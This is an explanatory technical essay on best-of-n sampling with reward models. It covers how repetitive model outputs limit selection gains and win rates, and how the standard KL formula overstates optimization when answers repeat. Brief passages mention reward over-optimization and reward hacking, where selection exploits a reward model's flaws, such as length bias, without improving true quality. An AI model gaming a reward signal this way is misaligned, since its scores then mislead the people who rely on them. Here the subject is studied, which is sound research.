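# How duplicate and low-diversity outputs limit selection against a reward model

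## Picking the best of several samples, and the ways samples can be alike

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program sends the same prompt to the model n times, a second model called the reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The method works only if the answers differ in ways that affect their scores, but many chatbots give nearly the same answer every time.

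Suppose a chatbot receives the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" eight times. Seven of its answers compare time to a river, with variations such as "a river carrying everything downstream" and "a river nobody steps out of", and one compares it to a thief. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 answers to this prompt from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appears in 80.5% of them. At that rate, eight independent answers would include six or seven rivers on average, and roughly one batch in six would have a river in every answer. Time is close to a worst case, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. A reward model can give the top score to the best-worded river or to the thief, but however good it is, it can't select a metaphor that the chatbot never produced.

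### From probabilities to a chosen answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a stop token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Two runs on the same prompt are more likely to differ when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly.

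After the words "Time is a", a model might give "river" a probability of 0.80, "thief" 0.15 and "candle" 0.05. Temperature is a decoding setting that changes these probabilities without changing the model. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01. "River" remains the most likely word in both cases. The model together with its decoding settings is the sampling policy, which many papers call the reference policy.

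Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. The three words have an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for three equally likely words and 0 for a single certain word. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of options. Here it is 1.85, so the draw is about as varied as one between slightly fewer than two equally likely words. At temperature 2, the effective number is 2.6.

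A reward model is used in place of a human judge. Developers show annotators two responses to one prompt, ask which is better, and train a model on many such comparisons to give each response a single score. Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, which is to take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that has a single output. Training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that annotators prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

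Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as the survey, gives an example in which four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Best-of-4 returns the response that scored 0.7. A single random draw would score 0.425 on average, so selection gains 0.275. This gain is possible because of the reward spread, the standard deviation of the scores among samples for one prompt, which is 0.19 here. If all four responses had been copies of one another, the spread and the gain would both have been zero. Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Some developers also fine-tune the model on the winning responses, a procedure called rejection sampling. They commonly draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

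Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but in practice it usually samples from a model that has already been tuned, and tuning tends to reduce variety. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Instruction tuning on example answers then teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning follows, changing the parameters using the same kind of human comparisons that reward models are trained on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) skip the separate reward model and train on the preferred and rejected responses themselves. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the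 united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then drifts to the governor of Florida, executive orders and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had both instruction and preference tuning, answers the same prompt with two sentences about Bush's presidency and stops.

RLHF algorithms usually penalize a model for straying from the model it started as. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over all possible outputs, weighted by their new probabilities. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it also has a KL divergence because selection changes how often each answer reaches the user. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and one scores higher. Best-of-2 returns the lower-scoring answer only when both samples produce it, which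 happens one time in four. The higher-scoring answer's probability therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls to 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or 0.13 nats.

### Same text, same meaning, same score

An exact duplicate has exactly the same text as another sample. Exact duplicates are common among short answers. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), an early study of the chatbot's humour, 25 jokes made up about 90% of all those collected, and the four most frequent made up more than half. Repeats don't necessarily indicate a defect. Eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die will repeat a number about 80% of the time, and people who complete the phrase "as busy as a ..." will also repeat each other's answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out.

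The chance that two independent samples are identical, called the collision probability, is the sum of the squares of the outputs' probabilities. For "river", "thief" and "candle" it is 0.665. Its inverse, 1.5, is another effective number of outputs, and it gives more weight to the most common outputs than the entropy-based figure does. The collision probability falls quickly with length. If two samples that have matched so far have a 90% chance of matching on the next token, they match through ten tokens about 35% of the time and through 200 tokens less than once in a billion. Long texts repeat only where the model is nearly certain of every token. With 99.9% agreement per token, the chance of a match over 200 tokens is 82%. Sentence-length answers fall in between. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that two different Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social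 media page about success and wealth, both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

When long answers repeat each other, they usually repeat the meaning rather than the wording. A semantic duplicate is a sample that is worded differently from another but has the same content or takes the same approach. Which samples count as duplicates is a matter of judgement. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The group trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs to apply this rule, and it agreed with people on 79% of a further 100 pairs. They then counted the distinct answers among ten samples. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8, while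 the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7. Those models are now old, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found the same repetition in newer open models, whose samples for one prompt read as paraphrases of one another.

Making answers longer does not stop them from being alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When Liu grouped the answers by shared word pairs, all ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions. The share was 79% when Liu grouped them by embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a subset of 200 questions with answers of 200 tokens, the word-pair share was still 33.5%. The experiments used open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so these shares may not hold for larger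 models.

Responses can also differ in both text and meaning and still get equal scores. Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two poems with the same title but different lines, neither obviously better. A reward model that scores them equally predicts that annotators would split evenly. That may well be right, but best-of-n then has to choose arbitrarily. Different texts rarely tie exactly when scores have many decimal places. Ties become common, for responses of any length, when researchers round the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did in mapping a reward model's output to whole numbers from 1 to 10, or when answers are scored only as correct or incorrect.

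Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each item they tested and found that reward models match these judgements less well when responses have similar overall quality but annotators disagree about them. A small lead in score on such prompts is therefore weak evidence of a better answer.

Exact duplicates always tie, because the reward model computes the same number from the same text. One paraphrase, however, may outscore another by half a point because it is longer or ends more smoothly, so best-of-n can raise the score within a batch of semantic duplicates without giving the reader a new idea. The higher-scoring paraphrase is sometimes better written, but it may only be longer, and Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF.

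### Measuring variety

Researchers use a few measures of variety in a batch, each sensitive to a different kind of similarity between samples.

The oldest diversity measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a batch by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.625. Longer texts get lower values simply because they repeat common words more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, correct for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random draws from the vocabulary would give. Self-BLEU compares each sample with the rest of the batch using BLEU, a measure of phrase overlap from machine translation, and averages the results, so unlike with distinct-n, a high value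 means little variety. These measures depend on exact overlap, as Fortier and colleagues note, so they count a paraphrase as new.

Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of samples. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. An embedding distance is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, against 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that random pairs are too low a baseline, because answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remains, since pairs in the earlier study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often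 as these different-idea pairs do.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of dissimilar samples. It is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues of the K-by-K similarity matrix, after dividing the matrix by K. The score is 1 when all K samples are identical and K when they are all unrelated. It depends on the embedding, so two answers with a similarity of 0.7 get a score of 1.5 even if a reader would call them two separate ideas.

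Largest-cluster share is simpler. A person or a model sorts the samples by meaning, and the measure is the fraction in the biggest group. For example, 80.5% of the time metaphors used a river. The measure leaves out everything outside that group, so Schaeffer and colleagues read it alongside an effective number. Even together, the two measures can mislead. The effective number was 6.2 for all the time metaphors but only 1.9 for the answers that committed to a single metaphor, because some models had offered several to choose from.

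Word-based and meaning-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the adjusted distinct n-gram figure rose from 0.23 for a 7-billion-parameter base model to 0.80 for a tuned version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Best-of-n selects only on the reward score, which none of these measures includes.

Similar samples raise the questions of how much selection can gain and how to measure the optimization it applies. The measurement matters because of over-optimization, in which selection or training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers usually quote a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, where n is the number of samples. This value depends only on n, so it is 1.20 nats for eight samples whether the answers are all different or all the same.

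## Theory: how repeated samples cap the gain from selection

Suppose a model gives one common answer to a prompt with probability 0.9 and each of 100 rare answers with probability 0.001, and 16 samples are drawn. An answer with probability p is absent from all n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Summing this probability over all possible answers gives the expected number of distinct answers. The common answer is almost certain to appear, so it adds about 1. Each rare answer has a chance of 1 − 0.999^16, or about 0.016, so the hundred of them add 1.6. The batch holds about 2.6 distinct answers on average. A model that gave all 101 answers equally often would average about 14.9 distinct answers.

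The collision probability of this toy policy is 0.9² + 100 × 0.001², or 0.81, so its effective number of outputs is 1.2. Sixteen samples form 120 pairs, of which about 97 match on average. In 18.5% of batches (0.9^16), every sample is the common answer, so selection has no effect.

### The chance that best-of-n returns each answer

The gain from selecting within such a batch depends on where the common answer ranks. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the exact distribution of the returned answer in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For an answer y, let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n samples scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. Likewise, it scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns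 y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

If the common answer scores worst, F⁻ is 0 and F is 0.9, so best-of-16 returns it only when all 16 samples are that answer, which happens 18.5% of the time. If it scores best, F⁻ is 0.1 and F is 1, and best-of-16 almost always returns it. If half of the rare answers score above it and half below, the chance is 0.95^16 − 0.05^16, or 44%.

The derivation assumes that the model has finitely many possible answers and that no two share a score. If some answers tie, the formula gives the combined probability of the tied group. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, drops the assumption that every answer has a different score, which is rarely true in practice, and proves that best-of-n scores at least as high as a single sample at every quantile. Selection therefore can't lower the expected reward-model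 score, though it can fail to raise it.

### Win rates

The win rate is the chance that one policy's response scores above another's, counting a tie as half a win. Here we compare best-of-n with a single sample from the same model. An answer y beats a fresh sample with probability F⁻(y) and ties with it with probability F(y) − F⁻(y), so its win rate is the average of F(y) and F⁻(y), which Beirami and colleagues call the calibrated reward. The win rate of best-of-n is the average calibrated reward of the answers it returns.

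Their upper bound on this win rate is n/(n+1). Best-of-n draws n samples, and its opponent draws one from the same distribution. If no two of these n + 1 samples tie, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1). For n = 16, the bound is 0.94.

Repeats break the assumption behind that figure, because an answer can only tie with a copy of itself. When the toy policy's common answer scores best, best-of-16 returns it almost every time, but nine times out of ten the opponent is the same answer. A tie counts as half a win, so the win rate is 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 0.55. More samples don't help, since no answer has a higher calibrated reward. In general, if the top-scoring answer has probability e, the win rate tends to 1 − e/2 as n grows and never exceeds it. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers, for which the limit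 is 0.75.

When the common answer scores worst, 18.5% of best-of-16 batches contain only that answer, which has a calibrated reward of 0.45. In the remaining batches, best-of-16 returns a rare answer, usually one near the top of the ranking. The overall win rate is 0.87. The limit is now 0.9995, because the top-scoring answer has a probability of only 0.001.

| Samples | Expected distinct answers | n/(n+1) | Win rate, common answer best | Win rate, common answer in the middle | Win rate, common answer worst |
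|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 7.2 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)/2 times the collision probability. They write this bound in terms of the order-2 Rényi entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the collision probability. For the toy policy the bound is about 6, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed one half. The bound is useful when repeats are rare. For 1,000 equally likely answers and 16 samples, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.0075, and the true shortfall is about a millionth. No formula based on the collision probability alone could do much better for a collapsed model, because the toy policy's shortfall is 0.39 when the common answer is ranked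 highest and 0.07 when it is ranked lowest, with a collision probability of 0.81 in both cases.

Fixing n in advance also wastes samples when a model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule called rewind-and-repeat, which draws one sample at a time until a score reaches a chosen threshold. If a single sample reaches the threshold with probability w, the rule needs 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. When the common answer scores worst and the threshold is just above its score, the rule averages ten draws and wins 95% of the time, which beats best-of-16 with fewer draws on average. When the common answer scores best and the threshold equals its score, the rule averages 1.1 draws and matches best-of-16's win rate of 55%. The rule needs a sensible threshold, and it never stops if the threshold is above every score the model's outputs can receive.

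Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use the scores to decide whether a second batch is worth drawing. They convert each score to its quantile among the model's scores for that prompt, F(y), and treat the quantile as a win rate. This works well for continuous scores. If the best response so far is at the 0.9 quantile, 16 more samples raise the expected quantile of the best by 0.051. They note that the closed formula used to calculate this gain fails for discrete scores such as pass or fail. If one sample in ten passes and none has passed yet, the current quantile is also 0.9, but the expected rise from 16 more samples is 0.081. Repeated answers can also make the quantile differ from the win rate. When the toy policy's common answer scores best, it has a quantile of 1 but a win rate of 0.55.

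Exact duplicates lower the win rate only because they tie. If the common answer is split into 900 paraphrases, each with probability 0.001 and a slightly different score, the collision probability drops from 0.81 to 0.001 and the win rate of best-of-16 returns to 0.94, although 90% of the samples still have the same meaning. A win by a thousandth of a point counts as much as a win by three points, so the win rate can be high even when the improvement is negligible. The size of the improvement depends on how spread out the rewards are.

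### How much the score rises

The gain from selection, in points, is the expected score of the best of n samples minus the expected score of a single sample. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Mroueh shows that it is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1) between best-of-n and the sampling policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain can't exceed the standard deviation of a single sample's score times the square root of that bound. For 16 samples, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations for any distribution of scores.

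If scores are Gaussian, the expected best of n samples is exactly the mean plus c_n standard deviations, where c_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The constant is 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. Doubling the number of samples from 16 to 32 therefore raises the expected best score by only 0.3 standard deviations.

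Suppose an untuned model's scores have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while a tuned model's have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.3. The tuned model is far better on average with one sample, and it still leads with 16, when its expected best score is 2.03 and the untuned model's is 1.77. The untuned model overtakes it once c_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in spreads, which is 1.5/0.7, or 2.143. This happens at 39 samples, since c_38 is 2.140 and c_39 is 2.151. At 100 samples, the expected best score is 2.51 for the untuned model and 2.25 for the tuned one.

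The crossover depends heavily on how much spread the tuned model keeps. If that spread were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the untuned model would need between 400 and 500 samples to overtake the tuned one. At 0.8 it would need more than a trillion, so it would never overtake in practice. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a loss of this kind in real models, where reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered the quality of best-of-n at large n.

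When the spread is small, a better selection or training method helps little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a Gaussian model no policy can gain more than σ√(2K), where σ is the spread and K is the policy's KL divergence from the sampling policy. Mroueh proves a bound of the same form for any scores with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, though σ is then a tail parameter that can exceed the spread. Using the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-16, the Gaussian bound is 1.92 times the spread, and best-of-16 already gains 1.77 times the spread.

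### Are real scores Gaussian?

The Gaussian formula can be far off for the toy policy. Suppose the rare answers all score 1 and the common answer scores 0, or the reverse. The spread is 0.3 in both cases, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.53 from 16 samples. If the rare answers are better, the average score is 0.1 and the expected best is 0.81, a gain of 0.71. If they are worse, the average is already 0.9 and the gain is 0.1. The difference comes from the skew of the scores. Selection gains more than the spread suggests when the scores have a long tail of high values, and less when the long tail is of low values.

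Aouad and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption on four prompts. They drew 8,192 responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four score distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness ranging from −0.75, for a prompt about motivational stories, to −0.22 (a Gaussian has 0). On prompts like these, the Gaussian formula probably overstates the gain somewhat, though much less than it does for the toy policy whose common answer scores highest, which has a skewness of −2.7.

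Best-of-n selects mainly from the upper tail of the scores, so a lopsided middle may matter little. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, collected 5,000 scores for Llama 3.2 1B's completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian curve. They therefore fit the mean and spread to the tail alone and apply the same formula with c_n. The plots from Aouad and colleagues show departures from a Gaussian in the tails as well, so the two groups' findings don't entirely agree. Both groups show only a few cases, all from small models.

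*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, proves that when the upper tail of scores is Gaussian and the number of samples n is large, the expected best score is close to the tail's mean plus a constant times the tail's spread. If all scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected best of 16 samples is almost equal to the average of the top tenth of scores (1.77 and 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, respectively). A model could therefore lose most of its low-scoring answers, and much of its overall spread in scores, with little effect on its expected best-of-16 score.

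A wide spread of scores also doesn't imply a wide spread of quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that, with real reward models, correct answers can score higher on average while wrong answers dominate the highest scores. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1.5 and a spread of 0.3, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. In a batch with 39 of each, the highest-scoring wrong answer has a higher expected score than the highest-scoring correct one. Extra spread would then raise the selected answer's score but lower accuracy.

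### Does tuning have to shrink the gain?

The comparison assumes that the tuned model lost 70% of its spread. Li and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, write that reward-guided fine-tuning reduces diversity and so removes the randomness that best-of-n relies on. This is an empirical finding about models trained in practice. An idealized case shows that it doesn't follow from the usual training objective.

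When RLHF maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that, with finitely many outputs, the tilted policy is the only optimum. The objective for any policy equals a constant minus 1/β times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted one, so it is largest only when the two policies are the same.

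If scores are Gaussian with mean m and spread s, the tilt multiplies their density by e^(β × score). Completing the square shows that the result is also Gaussian, with mean m + βs² and the same spread, so the gain from best-of-n remains c_n × s. For example, the untuned model has mean 0 and spread 1, and a tilt with β = 1.5 raises the mean to 1.5 and leaves the spread at 1. Best-of-16 from the tilted model has an expected score of 3.27, compared with 2.03 for the tuned model in the earlier comparison. The untuned model has a lower expected score than the tilted model at every n.

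The Gaussian is a special case because it has no skew and no highest score. In general, a slight tilt widens the spread if the scores have a long upper tail and narrows it if they have a long lower tail. The scores for all four prompts tested by Aouad and colleagues had a long lower tail. For these prompts, a tilt large enough to raise the mean by a tenth of the spread would reduce the variance by roughly 2% to 7.5%. These scores come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, so they show that the objective itself can cause some narrowing, but not how much to expect elsewhere.

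A reward with a peak narrows the outputs more clearly. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026), which concerns flow-based generators rather than language models, analyses a case where the output is a Gaussian-distributed number and the reward falls with the square of its distance from a target. Tilting moves the outputs towards the target and divides their variance by 1 + 2λσ², where σ² is the original variance and λ is the strength of the tilt. When σ² and λ are both 1, the variance falls to a third. A preference for one ideal answer length might have a similar effect, since it would make answers that are too short or too long rarer.

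With finitely many outputs, a strong enough tilt puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the common answer in the toy policy scores 0 and the rare ones score 1. A tilt with β = 2.2 makes the common answer as likely as all the rare ones combined, and the spread rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the gain from best-of-16 falls from 0.71 to 0.5, because the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the maximum stays at 1. Tilting further brings the average close to 1, and both the spread and the gain approach zero. A language model has an enormous number of possible long answers, so it may be far from this limit. In the Gaussian example, about 7% of the untuned model's answers scored above the tilted model's mean.

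### Two reasons for a small gain

Two hypothetical models each give one answer with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.001. The better answer scores 1 point and the worse one scores 0. If the first model usually gives the better answer, a single sample averages 0.999 points and best-of-16 averages almost exactly 1, so selection gains only 0.001 because there is little room to improve. If the second model usually gives the worse answer, best-of-16 raises the average from 0.001 to 0.016. That gain of 0.015 still leaves the average almost a full point below the better answer's score.

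The two models are hard to distinguish by their samples. Each produces only its usual answer in 98.4% of batches of 16, so all the scores in those batches are equal. The reward spread over many samples is 0.03 for both. For the first model, it makes sense to draw one sample instead of 16. The second model needs about 690 samples for an even chance of producing its better answer once, so changing the sampling policy is likely to be more efficient than increasing n. To find out which case applies, a developer needs to score the usual answer against answers from outside the batch, such as those from people, another model, or the same model before tuning.

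Some evidence suggests that training makes a model concentrate on high-scoring answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) split its training data by reward, ran one pass of reinforcement learning and measured the entropy of the first token of each response. Entropy was substantially lower in the high-reward group, and the paper attributes most of the overall loss of entropy to greater confidence on high-reward samples. This is more consistent with a model that already gives its best answer than with one stuck on a worse answer. But a high score may not be the highest available, and the entropy of the first token is little evidence of whether the rest of a long response could have been better.

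## Theory: how repeated samples distort the measure of optimization

The standard KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, is exact only if the model never repeats an answer. After reinforcement learning, researchers instead use the model's outputs to estimate the KL divergence.

### Where the formula comes from

A model's possible answers to a prompt can be arranged along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest to highest score, with each taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the answer that covers it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost. That point lies below u only if all n points do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 everywhere for a single random point.

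The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between these two densities, which is log n + (n−1) log u. For the rightmost of n points, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or 0.19 nats for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

The calculation is about points on the line, and applying it to answers assumes that none repeat. If every answer covers a vanishingly short stretch, each point identifies a different answer and the figure is correct. If one answer covers 90% of the line, the rightmost point often gives the same answer as any other point would have. The formula still counts the move to the right, as though copies of one text were different answers.

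### How the formula spread

Beirami and colleagues list papers that use the formula, going back to *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, explains the formula by comparing best-of-n to taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give log n. The exact figure is up to one nat lower. The post adds in parentheses that the distribution must have no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. No language model strictly meets this condition, because every text it can write has some positive probability. Beirami and colleagues call the assumption implicit even though the post states it, but Mroueh found that most later work treated the formula as an equality.

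One of those papers, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), set the pattern for later studies of over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels. They then tracked the gold score while optimizing against the second model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and measured optimization by both methods in KL divergence.

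Researchers still report best-of-n results this way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a best-of-n test in which selection exploits a conventional reward model as KL increases, while the paper's own reward model stays in line with a gold one. Only n varies in a test like this, so a horizontal axis in nats shows n on a different scale unless researchers measure the divergence separately.

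### An upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that the standard formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. The gap between them is the KL divergence between the distribution of the rightmost point within an answer's stretch and a uniform distribution over that stretch, averaged over the answers that best-of-n returns. If the model has only one possible answer, its stretch is the whole line, so the true KL divergence is zero and the gap equals the formula's full value.

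Mroueh proves the same bound with the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the KL divergence between them. If the function is reversible, the divergence stays the same. Mroueh writes the score of one sample as a function of an exponentially distributed random number, and the best of n scores as the same function of the largest of n such numbers. The KL divergence between the largest number and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. When answers repeat, many numbers lead to the same answer, so the function isn't reversible and the divergence can fall.

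Mroueh's version also covers different answers with equal scores, which can make the true KL divergence lower than the formula's value even when no text is repeated. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a model never repeats a text, a checker scores each text only as pass or fail, and one text in ten passes. Best-of-16 raises the share that passes from 10% to 81%, but it chooses arbitrarily among the passing texts. The true KL divergence is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula.

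Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two answers share a score, the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the collision probability. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves a more general bound, which for best-of-n is half as large. Both bounds can be very loose. For 1,000 equally likely answers and 16 samples, the first allows a gap of 0.48 nats and the second 0.24, while the true gap is about 0.00001. The bounds are most useful for long, varied responses. With 64 samples and a collision probability of one in a million, for example, the first guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats.

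At the other extreme, the gap grows without limit. Let e be the probability of the top-scoring answer. As n grows, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, so its probability rises from e to nearly 1 and the KL divergence approaches log(1/e). The divergence cannot exceed this value, because selection never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 1/e. The standard formula keeps growing with log n, so once n × e is large, the gap is close to log(n × e) − 1.

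Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2^n, so the true KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula exceeds this limit at five samples and gives 5.9 nats at 1,000. The win rate settles at its limit of 0.75 long before then, after which more samples increase the reported KL divergence but change almost nothing else.

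The same bound appears in blockwise best-of-n, which generates a response in short blocks and selects the best of n candidates for each. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence is at most the standard formula times the expected number of blocks. Short blocks repeat far more often than whole responses, so this bound is probably looser in practice.

### The toy policy in nats

The figures in the table come from applying Beirami and colleagues' exact distribution to the toy policy from the previous section, which has one common answer with probability 0.9 and 100 rare ones with probability 0.001 each. The figures are not from their paper.

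| Samples | Standard formula | True KL, common answer best | True KL, common answer in the middle | True KL, common answer worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.11 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

If the common answer scores best, best-of-16 raises its probability from 0.9 to almost 1. The true KL divergence is then log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, about a seventeenth of the standard figure. If the common answer scores worst, selection moves most of the probability onto the rare answers, and the true divergence is 1.50 nats. That is almost exactly the standard figure multiplied by the 81.5% chance that at least one of the 16 samples is a rare answer.

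As with the win rate, the ranking matters as much as the collision probability. The columns for the middle and worst rankings show that the error can shrink before it grows. With 64 samples, a batch nearly always contains some rare answers, and the formula is close to the true figure. By 10,000 samples, best-of-n consistently returns the single top-scoring answer, and the true figure has levelled off at log 1,000.

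### Estimating the true figure

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs one more number, the probability ε that the sampling policy gives to the returned answer. A program can compute ε by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, using the same decoding settings as the sampling did. The estimate is the sum of two terms:

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n−1) log(1 − ε) − (n−1)/n]

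[1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε)

The estimator treats the returned answer as the top-scoring one, so it covers the line from 1 − ε to 1. The first term is the contribution of the rest of the line, from 0 to 1 − ε, calculated as if no answer there repeated. Its factor (1 − ε)^n is the chance that none of the n samples is the returned answer. In the second term, 1 − (1 − ε)^n is the chance that at least one sample is the returned answer, which is that answer's probability after selection. Multiplying this probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the original probability, ε, gives the answer's own contribution.

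When n × ε is very small, the second term is close to zero and the first is almost the standard formula. When n × ε is large, the first term is close to zero and the second approaches log(1/ε). For 16 samples from the toy policy, the estimate is 0.11 nats if best-of-n returns the common answer and 1.84 nats if it returns a rare one. A single batch can therefore be misleading, so researchers need to average over many. If the common answer scores worst, the average is 1.51 nats, very close to the true value of 1.50.

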